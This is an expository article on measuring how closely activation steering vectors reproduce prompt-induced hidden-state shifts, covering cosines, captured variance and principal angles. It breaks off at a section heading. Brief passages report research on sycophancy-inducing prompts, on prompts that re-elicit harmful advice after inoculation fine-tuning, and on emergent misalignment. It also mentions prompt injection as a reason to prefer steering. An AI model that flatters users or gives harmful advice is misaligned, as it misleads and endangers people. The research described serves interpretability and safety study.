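# Measures for comparing prompt-induced activation shifts with steering directions: cosines, captured variance, principal angles and centered kernel alignment

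## Prompt-induced shifts and steering vectors

A prompt changes the internal state of a language model. Activation steering also changes it, by adding a fixed vector while the model generates text. Researchers compare the two changes to find out whether steering does the same thing as the prompt. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Other measures give the share of the prompt's change that lies along the steering directions, or the principal angles between two sets of directions. Centered kernel alignment measures how similarly two sets of states arrange the same inputs. Some researchers also fit a map from the states without the prompt to the states with it. Each measure leaves something out, and the same prompt and steering vector can score high on one measure and low on another.

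### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector by adding the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on that token alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

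A hidden state, or activation, is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer adds to a running vector, usually called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Identifying a hidden state requires specifying the text, the token and the layer. Early layers tend to carry grammar and local meaning, while later layers tend to carry more abstract content.

Each token's state is computed only from that token and the ones before it, so a prompt at the start of a conversation can affect every token after it. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), prompting adds new token states that later tokens can use, while steering changes existing states.

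### The shift that a prompt causes

Suppose a query goes through the model twice, once with a prompt and once without. Pick a token that occurs in both runs, pick a layer, and subtract:

d = h(with prompt) − h(without prompt)

The vector d is the prompt-induced shift for that query, at that token and layer. The rest of the text has to be the same in both runs, because if the model generated a separate answer in each, d would also reflect the differences between the answers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, therefore let the model write an answer under the prompt, place the same answer after the unprompted query, and subtract the activations token by token. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, use the hidden state at the last token of the input, so no answer is involved. They also compare one instruction with another rather than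 with no prompt. Their baseline is sometimes an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?", and the resulting vector depends on which baseline they use.

The size of the shift also depends on the token position. In answers that a prompt had pushed towards sycophancy (flattering the user), Heyman and Vandeputte found large shifts at sentence markers and at points where the answer could turn flattering or not, but the prompt barely moved the hidden state on many other tokens. A shift measured at one position may therefore not be typical of the prompt's effect.

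There is also an ambiguity about layers. Subtracting a fully unprompted run gives the accumulated shift, meaning everything the prompt has caused from the first layer up to this one. The local shift is only what this layer adds by drawing on the prompt. To isolate it, Heyman and Vandeputte feed the prompted states from the layer below into the layer, but swap the states of the prompt's own tokens for states from an unprompted run. They then subtract the result from the ordinary prompted state. The two quantities fit together as follows:

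accumulated shift = local shift + what the layer makes of the shift it inherits

A layer can therefore have a large accumulated shift and add almost nothing itself. In all three models plotted token by token, some layers made nearly no local contribution except on the first few tokens of the question, but the accumulated shift grows with depth. Cheng and Kriegeskorte saw the same growth in six models, where the normalized squared distance between states under two instructions rose from 0.0001–0.01 in early layers to 0.1–1 at the top.

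The local shift seems to help identify which layer to steer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer with a high local contribution or the layer right after it. But a vector added at one layer has to substitute for everything the prompt has done up to that layer, so the accumulated shift is the natural comparison. Unless qualified, "prompt-induced shift" means the accumulated shift.

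### Many queries at once

One query says little about a prompt, so researchers collect shifts over many. Describing the collection takes a little geometry.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (3, 1) = 3 + 2 = 5. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles, and a vector's dot product with itself is its squared length. The projection of a vector onto a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. The span of several vectors is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. One vector spans a line, and two that aren't parallel span a plane. The first principal component of a cloud of points is the direction in which the points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to those before it.

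Now write the shifts for n queries under one another, all from the same layer and token position. The result is the shift matrix, with one row per query. (Cheng and Kriegeskorte arrange their hidden states in this way, in one matrix per instruction, and subtracting one matrix from the other gives the shifts.) The average row is the mean shift m, and every row is the mean shift plus a deviation of its own:

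dᵢ = m + rᵢ

The deviations sum to zero. Because of that, the cross terms vanish when one adds up squared lengths, and the total splits cleanly:

Σ|dᵢ|² = n|m|² + Σ|rᵢ|²

The term n|m|² belongs to what the prompt does to every query alike, and Σ|rᵢ|² to what it does differently from one query to the next. The same algebra shows how well a constant vector can do. If one adds a vector c to every unprompted state, the squared distances to the prompted states sum to

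Σ|dᵢ − c|² = Σ|rᵢ|² + n|m − c|²

This is smallest when c equals m, which still leaves Σ|rᵢ|², the spread around the mean. How large this spread is for real prompts has to be measured. For the instructions that Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried, the mean shift explained more of the change than any of the more complicated kinds of map added to it, but not all of it.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's hidden states during generation to change its behavior. Early methods ran a separate optimization to find each vector. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses subtraction instead. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added it at that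 layer while the model processed other text. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

A single pair of words makes for a noisy vector, and the common practice now is to average over many examples:

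v = (average hidden state of examples with the behavior) − (average hidden state of examples without it)

Braun used the difference in means to compute a steering vector for short-sightedness from questions such as whether the model would like 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. He ran each question through the model twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and took the hidden states at the position of that letter. He used 250 questions for each vector.

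The average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages, so the vector is the same however the examples are paired. The individual differences do depend on the pairing, and Braun points out that a measure of how well the vector agrees with each of them does too.

Difference in means produces a v equal to the mean shift when the examples with the behavior are prompted queries and the examples without it are the same queries unprompted. Heyman and Vandeputte list three earlier methods that build their vectors from prompted runs in roughly this way. Close agreement between such a vector and the prompt's mean shift is partly a result of how the vector was built, so it is weaker evidence than agreement with a vector from unrelated data.

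Different texts and token positions can yield different steering vectors for the same behavior. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports experiments on three models and four families of tasks that varied only the text and token position used to obtain the vector and kept the intervention fixed. Steering success changed substantially. The strong vectors came from states in which the model was about to produce or continue the behavior. The presence of the behavior in the text did not by itself explain which vectors worked.

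Constant steering replaces each hidden state h with h + a·v, using the same steering vector v and strength a for every query and every steered token. The effect on the output can still vary, because it depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. The output changes strongly for some queries, hardly at all for others, and in the wrong direction for some.

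### Why compare them

An attacker can override a prompt by slipping other instructions into the input, and a prompt that works every time can be hard to write. A constant vector contains no text to override, and an operator can adjust its strength. If a prompt acted on the model like a constant vector, steering could replace it, and the vector would also be a short description of what the prompt does.

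According to Heyman and Vandeputte, the accumulated shifts act "like a constant vector" only if they all lie along a single direction and have the same length at every token. Strictly, they must also point the same way along that line, since shifts of equal length could still be opposite. In their measurements, the shifts in flattering answers vary in length, so the length condition fails. They go on to train steering models that vary the strength from token to token.

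Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in the continuous space of hidden states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a state steered with a difference-in-means vector almost surely matches none of them. Zhu and Zhu show that an exact match is possible for the output of a single attention head. Under mild conditions, adding a suitable vector to one existing token reproduces the output that an extra prompt token would have caused in that head. The vector depends on the prompt, the context and the state of the attending token, and the proof holds the rest of the context fixed. In their experiments, the match generally got worse as the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens grew.

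Prompting and steering may still affect behavior in very similar ways. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats examples in a prompt as evidence for a concept and steering as a change in the concept's prior probability, so the two effects add on the log-odds scale. The paper's model predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers to yes-or-no questions about personality with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out steering strengths. This is good evidence that both methods can make the same answer more or less likely, but it doesn't show that they pass through similar hidden states.

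So the agreement is a matter of degree, and single-number measures of similarity sometimes predict behavior. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on harmful advice under a system prompt that called the model malicious, a method meant to keep the bad behavior from appearing without that prompt. They then looked for other prompts that brought it back. Their predictor was the cosine, averaged over questions, between the hidden state under a test prompt and the mean hidden state of the training examples. At the best layer, its rank correlation with the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter one. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

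That is an impressive result for one averaged cosine, but it is a correlation, it concerns whole hidden states rather than shifts, and it did not involve steering. In steering experiments, the relationship between cosine and behavior is less clear. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B, computed for the same cue from different datasets, had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but no effect on behavior. In another model, the vector from one dataset aligned with none of the others but still transferred to a different dataset.

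The claim that "steering reproduces the prompt" is ambiguous. It can mean that steering matches the prompt's outputs on average, for example by producing the same proportion of formal answers over a thousand queries. It can also mean that steering produces the same output as the prompt for each query, which is a much stronger claim.

### An example with four queries

In a toy example, a model has hidden states with four entries and receives four queries. The prompt shifts the first entry of every state by 3. It also raises the second entry by 4 for queries 1 and 2 and lowers it by 4 for queries 3 and 4. Steering uses the vector e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) with strength 3.

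| Query | Without prompt | Prompt-induced shift | With prompt | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, −2, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (3, 4, −2, 0) | (3, 0, −2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (3, −4, 0, 0) | (3, −4, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 0, 2) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, −2) | (3, −4, 0, 0) | (3, −4, 0, −2) | (3, 0, 0, −2) |
| Average | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |

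The four shifts form the rows of the shift matrix. Steering adds their average, (3, 0, 0, 0), which is the best possible constant vector, so the average steered state equals the average prompted state. Yet none of the four steered states matches its prompted counterpart, because the shifts also change the second entry, and steering omits those changes because they cancel out in the average. Whether a measure of agreement should score this as a perfect match, a poor one, or something in between can't be determined from the table alone, since it doesn't show what the rest of the model does with the second entry.

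## Cosine similarity and the share of a shift that a direction captures

In the example with four queries, averaging the prompt-induced shifts and then taking the cosine with the steering vector e₁ gives 1.0, while taking the cosine for each query and then averaging gives 0.6. Papers report both numbers as "the cosine similarity", and some also use that name for a comparison of the shifts with one another.

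### Three cosines

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product over the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With a steering vector v, shifts dᵢ and a mean shift m, there are three things one might compute:

| Quantity | What it compares | Value for e₁ in the example |
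|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the mean shift | v with m | 1.0 |
| Average cosine over queries | v with each dᵢ | 0.6 |
| Pairwise cosine | each dᵢ with every other dⱼ | 0.15 |

The mean shift (3, 0, 0, 0) lies exactly along e₁, so its cosine with e₁ is 1.0. Each single shift has length 5 but extends only 3 along e₁, so its cosine is 3/5. The pairwise cosine doesn't involve the steering vector. Queries 1 and 2 have the same shift, and so do queries 3 and 4, so two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1. The other four pairs have a cosine of (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28, and the average over all six is 0.15.

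The cosine with the mean shift tends to be the most flattering of these, because averaging cancels whatever the shifts don't share. If all shifts have the same length L, then

cos(v, m) = (L / |m|) × average cos(v, dᵢ)

which in the example is 5/3 × 0.6 = 1. The gap can be much wider. Suppose the shifts cancel so thoroughly that m is only a tenth as long as a single shift. A vector along m then has a cosine of 1.0 with the mean shift and, on average, 0.1 with the shifts themselves.

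The pairwise cosine is similarly related to the average over queries. If every shift is scaled to length 1 and ū is the average of the scaled shifts, a steering vector v of length 1 has an average cosine of v · ū over queries, which is at most |ū|. For n queries, the pairwise cosine is (n|ū|² − 1)/(n − 1), which is close to |ū|² when n is large. It is then roughly the square of the highest average cosine any steering vector could reach. A pairwise cosine of 0.09 in one paper and an average cosine of 0.3 in another may therefore describe equally consistent shifts.

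Braun keeps the two apart and plots both distributions for the 250 activation differences behind each steering vector. He relates steering success to the average cosine with the steering vector. He also compares steering vectors from different types of training prompt and finds cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but these are cosines between averages. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors for mathematical reasoning, also uses both kinds. It adds a vector at one layer and records the shift this causes in later layers. For single inputs, it calculates the cosine between that shift and the later layer's own steering vector, then averages the results. For the final layer, it compares average shifts. The shifts caused by steering at any two layers except the last have a cosine of at least 0.75. The shift caused by steering at the last layer has a cosine of only about 0.21 with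 the others. Because the 0.75 is a cosine between averages, the vectors could still act rather differently on a given input.

### What a cosine leaves out

Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. Adding e₁ with strength 3 or 300 gives the same cosine with the prompt's shift, though strength 300 would probably ruin the generated text. Braun chose the cosine partly for this reason, which makes sense for testing only whether activation differences point the same way, but less sense for testing whether steering moves a hidden state to where the prompt would have moved it.

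Length also distorts the comparison when researchers take the cosine between a direction and a whole hidden state instead of a shift. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) splits a hidden state into its length and its cosine with the steering direction, and notes that adding a vector changes both. For query 1 in the example, the prompted state (3, 4, 2, 0) and the steered state (3, 0, 2, 0) have the same component along e₁, but their cosines with e₁ are 0.56 and 0.83. The cosines differ only because the prompted state has a larger component along e₂, which steering did not change. This difference makes steering appear to overshoot the prompt.

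The cosine with the mean shift also doesn't measure spread. It would still be 1.0 if the prompt moved the second entry by ±400 instead of ±4. The average cosine over queries falls as the spread grows, but it doesn't show where the rest of each shift lies. In the example, the rest lies along one other direction, e₂, so one more steering vector would cover it. In a real model, the rest might lie along a thousand directions and give the same cosine.

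Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance. But a direction with a cosine of 0.2 to a shift accounts for only 0.2² = 4% of the shift's squared length. The share is computed from squared length because the squared lengths of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole vector.

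### The share captured with one constant strength

The captured share puts length and spread back in. Let v have length 1, and let a be the strength. Without steering, the average squared distance between the unprompted and prompted states is the average of |dᵢ|². Steering changes it to the average of |dᵢ − a v|², and the captured share is the fraction that steering removes:

share = 1 − average |dᵢ − a v|² / average |dᵢ|²

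Multiplying out the squared distance gives

average |dᵢ − a v|² = average |dᵢ|² − 2a (v · m) + a²

This is smallest at a = v · m, where steering has removed (v · m)². With the best constant strength, then,

constant share = (v · m)² / average |dᵢ|² = cos²(v, m) × |m|² / average |dᵢ|²

The first factor, a squared cosine, depends on the direction of the steering vector and is at most 1. The second depends only on the prompt, so it is an upper bound on the constant share of any steering vector. In the example this bound is 9/25 = 0.36, and e₁ reaches it because its cosine with the mean shift is 1. A cosine of 1 with the mean shift therefore doesn't guarantee a large constant share.

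The formula assumes the best strength. At any other strength the share is (2a (v · m) − a²) / average |dᵢ|². For e₁ this gives 0.20 at strength 1, 0.36 at strength 3, and 0 at strength 6, where the steered states are on average as far from the prompted states as the unsteered ones were. At strength 10 it is −1.6. So a negative share can come from a good direction with too much strength, and one should know whether an author fitted the strength or took it from a steering experiment. (The square also hides the sign. A vector pointing directly away from the mean shift gets the full share with a negative strength.)

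### The share captured with a free strength for each query

Now let every query have its own strength aᵢ. The best choice is aᵢ = v · dᵢ, the length of the shift's projection onto v, and what remains of the shift is perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras the remainder has squared length |dᵢ|² − (v · dᵢ)², so

free share = average (v · dᵢ)² / average |dᵢ|²

The projections onto e₁ are 3, 3, 3 and 3, so its free share is again 9/25 = 0.36. The projections onto e₂ are 4, 4, −4 and −4, so its free share is 16/25 = 0.64, the highest of any single direction. But the constant share of e₂ is 0, because its projections average to zero.

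The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the free share exceeds the constant share by the variance of the projections v · dᵢ divided by the average |dᵢ|². If the two shares are equal, the prompt shifts activations by the same amount along v for every query.

The free share is also an average of squared cosines that gives long shifts more weight. Because the cosines are squared, e₂ can capture 64% of the squared length even though its cosines over the four queries (two at 0.8, two at −0.8) average 0.

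The best strengths, however, are computed from the shifts themselves, which requires the prompted states that steering was supposed to replace. The free share is an upper limit for methods that pick a strength per query, and a real method has to estimate the strengths from something available without the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte train a method that estimates each token's strength from the state before steering, as a linear function with negative values set to zero.

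For several kinds of formatting instruction, training barely reduced the squared error against the prompted states, and they conclude that a single direction can't represent what those prompts do. Some instructions in their test set take arguments, such as a request for two sections or for three, so it's hard to see how one vector could serve them all. The poor fit suggests that the free share is low but doesn't measure it, because the strengths may have been too hard to predict and the error they minimized also covered later layers.

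### Several directions at once

A steering subspace with two or more directions can capture more, and the calculation is the same once the directions are at right angles. One replaces the steering vectors with vectors q₁, …, qₖ of length 1 that are mutually perpendicular and have the same span. The usual procedure keeps the first vector, subtracts from the second its projection onto the first, rescales what is left to length 1, and carries on in the same way. The squared projections then add up:

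free share = Σⱼ average (qⱼ · dᵢ)² / average |dᵢ|²

constant share = Σⱼ (qⱼ · m)² / average |dᵢ|²

The second formula uses one strength per direction for all queries. Any combination of constant vectors is another constant vector, so the ceiling of |m|² / average |dᵢ|² still applies.

Adding up the shares of the original steering vectors gives the wrong total because the vectors are correlated. For example, the projections of the four shifts onto a third steering vector, w = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), are 5, 5, −1.4 and −1.4. Its free share is 0.54 and its constant share is 0.13.

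| Steering vectors | Sum of separate shares | Correct joint share |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ and w, constant | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| e₁ and w, free | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| e₂ and w, free | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The first sum exceeds the ceiling and the last exceeds 100%. The middle sum is too low, because e₁ and w together span the whole plane in which the shifts lie and so capture 100% of them. Whether a sum is too high or too low depends on the shifts, so there is no simple correction.

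Orthonormalizing gives the right total, but the split between the vectors depends on their order. If e₁ comes first, it gets 0.36 and the remainder of w gets 0.64. If w comes first, it gets 0.54 and the remainder of e₁ gets 0.46. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) avoids this dependence by taking three empathy vectors and removing from each its projection onto the span of the other two. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the remainders kept 95%, 89% and 86% of the original lengths, so each vector shared between about 10% and 26% of its squared length with the others. But these remainders are not perpendicular to one another, and the paper reports that the cosine between two of them changed sign. With two vectors, the sign always flips. For example, e₁ and w have a cosine of 0.6, and their remainders have a cosine of −0.6. The remainders can show what is unique to each vector,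 but their shares don't add up to the joint share either.

Steering vectors are often correlated. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), three principal components explain over 90% of the variance among the vectors for five personality traits. Five vectors span at most four dimensions after mean subtraction, which makes this figure a little less striking, but adding up the share of a shift that each vector captures would still clearly count some directions more than once.

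More directions also capture more of a shift by chance. A random k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space captures k/D of the squared length on average, which is 0.4% for 16 random directions out of 4,096 and about 3% for 128. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) controls for this. It projects prompts' hidden states onto the 16 or 128 leading components of the training data, relates the fraction captured to the changes that fine-tuning causes, and repeats the analysis with equal numbers of random directions. The relationship was much weaker with random directions. This may still be too easy a test for steering vectors, since hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Directions computed from unrelated text would be a harder test.

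### Squared length or variance

Many papers report "variance explained", which looks like a captured share but starts by subtracting the average row. In the example that leaves the deviations (0, ±4, 0, 0). The centered share of e₁ is then 0 and that of e₂ is 1, so the best possible constant vector explains none of the variance. The centered share is the variance of the projections v · dᵢ over the average |rᵢ|², and it fits together with the uncentered quantities as follows, where C is the ceiling |m|² / average |dᵢ|²:

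free share = C × cos²(v, m) + (1 − C) × centered share

| Direction | Cosine with mean shift | Constant share | Free share | Centered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| e₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| w | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Both versions are valid, but the centered share measures how the prompt's effect differs between queries, while the uncentered share measures its whole effect. Testing whether a subspace built from centered data contains a difference-in-means vector can therefore mislead. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, subtract the average from their contrast vectors before extracting the leading directions, explicitly so that the directions reflect covariance and not a mean offset. In the example, their procedure would find e₂ and leave out e₁. That suits their purpose of comparing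 the internal structure of different behaviors, but a low share for a constant steering vector in such a subspace would be weak evidence about steering.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) define a concept's scatter matrix as the covariance of its hidden states plus the squared displacement of its mean from the average over all concepts. They also show that the displacement can be misleading. When about 90% of the examples for ten concepts came from one cluster of topics, the steering vector computed as a plain displacement of means had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so that direction accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. If a prompt's test queries had the same skew as the steering data, the prompt's mean shift and the steering vector could both contain the topic, and their cosine would be high for a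 reason unrelated to the behavior.

The choice of denominator can matter as much as centering. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracts components from several hundred vectors representing roles a model can play. Between 4 and 19 components account for 70% of the variance among the role vectors. In 18,777 responses from a chat dataset, the components of this persona space explain between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance of the hidden states, depending on the model. This share is lower because the hidden states also vary with the content and syntax of the response. It is a share of the variance in whole states, not of a prompt-induced shift.

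### Held-out queries, long shifts and outlying coordinates

A share computed on the same queries that produced the steering vector is too high. Suppose the four queries were a random draw from a large population in which half the shifts are (3, 4, 0, 0) and half are (3, −4, 0, 0). The true ceiling, C, is 0.36. Four random queries will often include more of one kind than the other, so their mean shift tends to tilt towards e₂ and fit those queries better than new ones. On average, the mean shift of n queries captures a share of about C + (1 − C)/n on those queries and C − (1 − C)/n on new queries. These shares are 0.52 and 0.20 for n = 4, and both are within 0.003 of C for n = 250.

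The correction hardly matters for a single mean shift and a few hundred queries, but it becomes important when researchers fit a whole subspace to the shifts. If they fit 250 directions to 250 shifts, the directions span all the shifts and capture 100% of the sample, whatever the prompt does. Researchers can avoid this by fitting directions and constant strengths on some queries and computing the share on others. Cheng and Kriegeskorte do this in five rounds, holding out a different fifth of the data each time. A share on held-out queries can be negative, which means that the fitted vector predicts the shifts worse than assuming no shift.

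A stable steering vector does not guarantee a high share, because averaging enough examples can estimate the mean accurately even when that mean accounts for very little of any single difference. For most of Braun's 36 datasets, vectors from random subsets of 150 examples had cosines above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. Drawing the subsets from the same 500 examples raises these cosines, but a rough calculation that allows for the overlap shows that a cosine of 0.95 requires a ceiling of only about 4%.

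Squaring also gives long shifts a lot of weight. If a fifth token with the shift (0, 0, 50, 0) is added to the example, it contributes 2,500 to a total squared length of 2,600, and the free share of e₁ drops from 0.36 to 0.014 although the other four shifts are unchanged. Real models have tokens like this. The first token of a text often serves as an attention sink, a position that attracts much of the model's attention whatever the text says. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* notes that this token's hidden state has an unusual length and that early positions strongly affect statistics pooled over tokens. If a query's first token opens the text in the unprompted run but follows the prompt in the prompted run, part of its shift may reflect the change of position alone.

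Some researchers average over tokens within each text before they average over texts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which builds steering vectors from the shifts that fine-tuning causes, does this to keep long prompts from dominating. This is sensible for building the vector, but it changes the share that a direction captures. If the four shifts in the example came from two texts, each with one token of each kind, averaging within each text would give (3, 0, 0, 0) for both. The ceiling on the share would rise from 0.36 to 1.0 because averaging had already removed the spread, so shares for averaged texts are not comparable with shares for single tokens.

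Single coordinates can also dominate. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) defines an outlier coordinate partly by a variance more than ten times the median, and finds such coordinates in the late-layer hidden states of 7 of 17 models. Subtracting the unprompted state removes a large coordinate if it is constant, but one that varies with the prompt remains and may determine both the cosine and the share.

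In that paper's task, mapping vectors from one model to another, removing the ten leading directions changed the cosine with the correct vector by only 0.016, so outliers don't always matter. A simple check is to recompute the share without the first token and the few largest coordinates. Another option is to scale every shift to length 1, which turns the free share into a plain average of squared cosines, but it gives tokens that the prompt barely affected the same weight as any other.

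### Relative error and real prompts

Some authors report how far steering misses the prompted state instead of how much it captures. The relative error is the size of the remaining difference over the size of the prompt's shift. If one takes both sizes as root mean squares over all queries,

captured share = 1 − (relative error)²

In the example, each steered state is 4 away from its prompted counterpart and each shift has length 5, so the relative error is 0.8 and the share is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. An error that sounds moderate can mean a low share. At a relative error of 0.95, steering has captured less than 10% of the shift.

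The conversion fails if one averages per-token ratios. Suppose a prompt moves nine tokens by 3 along e₁ and a tenth by only 0.1, and steering adds 3 to all of them. The relative error is 0 for the first nine tokens and 2.9/0.1 = 29 for the tenth, so the average is 2.9, which suggests a very poor match even though the captured share is 0.90.

Captured shares for a real prompt and an independently built steering vector are hard to find in the 2025 and 2026 literature. Cheng and Kriegeskorte report something close to the upper limit on this share. Their measure for a pure translation is the constant share of the mean shift on held-out data, with the full squared distance between the two sets of states as the denominator. Translation explained the most overall and dominated in the early layers, where the prompt has changed the states least, so a high share there represents only a small shift.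 More flexible maps contributed mostly in the middle and late layers.

Heyman and Vandeputte use relative error to compare steering methods with prompts. For flattery in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, methods that steer at a single layer had an average relative error above 1 at that layer, so by this measure the steered states were further from the prompted states than the unsteered states were. The error fell below 1 in later layers.

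The captured share appears to be negative at the layer where steering happens, but I would be wary of judging the directions by that.

Their formula divides by the length of the prompt's shift at each token. This prompt barely shifts the activations at many tokens, so a constant vector produces very large ratios there, as in the ten-token case above. The share also depends on the vector's strength, and at the best constant strength it can't fall below zero on the data used to fit that strength.

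As a baseline in the same experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte also computed the relative error between different instructions that ask for the same trait, which did not produce identical shifts. From layer 10 onwards, their method of steering at every layer with token-specific strengths came closer to the prompted states than an equivalent prompt did. Steering with constant vectors at every layer also had a low error, even though single-layer steering did poorly at the layer where it was applied. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a constant shift towards the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

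## Principal angles between prompt and steering subspaces

In the example with four queries, every prompt-induced shift lies in the plane of e₁ and e₂. Steering with e₁ covers one direction of that plane, and a second steering vector might cover some or all of the rest. Comparing two planes takes more than one angle. The principal angles between two subspaces are the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, then the smallest such angle among directions orthogonal to those already chosen, and so on.

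### Building the two subspaces

A singular value decomposition of the shift matrix finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length in the rows, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The square of each direction's singular value is the squared length it accounts for. The first k directions span the prompt subspace, which has rank k. With one row per query, the subspace describes how the prompt shifts activations across different queries. If each row is instead the mean shift over queries for one paraphrase of the prompt, the subspace describes how the average effect depends on the wording.

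The steering subspace is the span of several steering vectors, which can come from different datasets or methods for one behavior, or from several behaviors. Even for one behavior, a single vector may not be enough, because two perpendicular steering vectors can improve performance by similar amounts. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to reproduce the gains that reinforcement learning gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model on science questions. They then trained further sets of vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every steered layer. The model answered 67.5% of the questions correctly with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth.

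Comparing two sets of vectors pair by pair can also mislead. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of how models carry knowledge between languages, points out that matching answers in two languages could have different directions even though both sets lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. In the example, the steering vectors e₂ and −e₁ have cosines of 0 with their respective counterparts e₁ and e₂, but both pairs span the same plane.

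### Definition and computation

*Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) gives the definition of principal angles and the standard algorithm for computing them. The cosine of the first principal angle, θ₁, is the largest value of u · v over unit vectors u in the prompt subspace and v in the steering subspace. Each later angle is defined the same way, except that u and v must be perpendicular to the vectors already chosen from their own subspaces. The number of angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace, so a 3-dimensional and a 10-dimensional subspace have three. The angles lie between 0° and 90° and never decrease from one to the next.

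The principal angles can be computed without a search, using an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length 1) for each subspace. If the columns of a matrix A are the basis of the prompt subspace and the columns of B are the basis of the steering subspace, each entry of AᵀB is the cosine between a column of A and a column of B. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

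Every unit vector in the prompt subspace has the form Ay, and every unit vector in the steering subspace has the form Bz, where y and z are also unit vectors. The dot product of Ay and Bz is yᵀ(AᵀB)z, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of AᵀB. Each later singular value is the largest dot product possible when each vector must also be orthogonal to the vectors already chosen from its subspace.

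Suppose that steering in the example uses e₁ and b = (0, 1/2, √3/2, 0). The prompt subspace is the plane of e₁ and e₂, so

AᵀB = [ e₁·e₁  e₁·b ; e₂·e₁  e₂·b ] = [ 1  0 ; 0  1/2 ]

The singular values are 1 and 1/2, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The definition gives the same angles. Both planes contain e₁, so the first angle is 0°. The remaining directions are e₂ in one plane and b in the other, and their cosine is 1/2, so the second angle is 60°.

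The angles don't depend on the choice of basis. Replacing e₁ and b with (e₁ + b)/√2 and (e₁ − b)/√2 gives the same plane. The entries of AᵀB become 0.71, 0.71, 0.35 and −0.35, but its singular values are still 1 and 1/2.

Small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines, because the cosine hardly changes near 0°. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which many language models run, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, the cosine of 5°, so it can't represent the cosines of angles between 0° and 5°. Björck and Golub instead compute the sines of small angles from the part of B that lies outside the prompt subspace.

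Nearly parallel steering vectors are a more serious problem, because a small error in either one can tilt the plane they span considerably. If two steering vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.95, a relative error of 5% in them could change a principal angle by up to about 25°, according to Björck and Golub's error bound.

### One number from several angles

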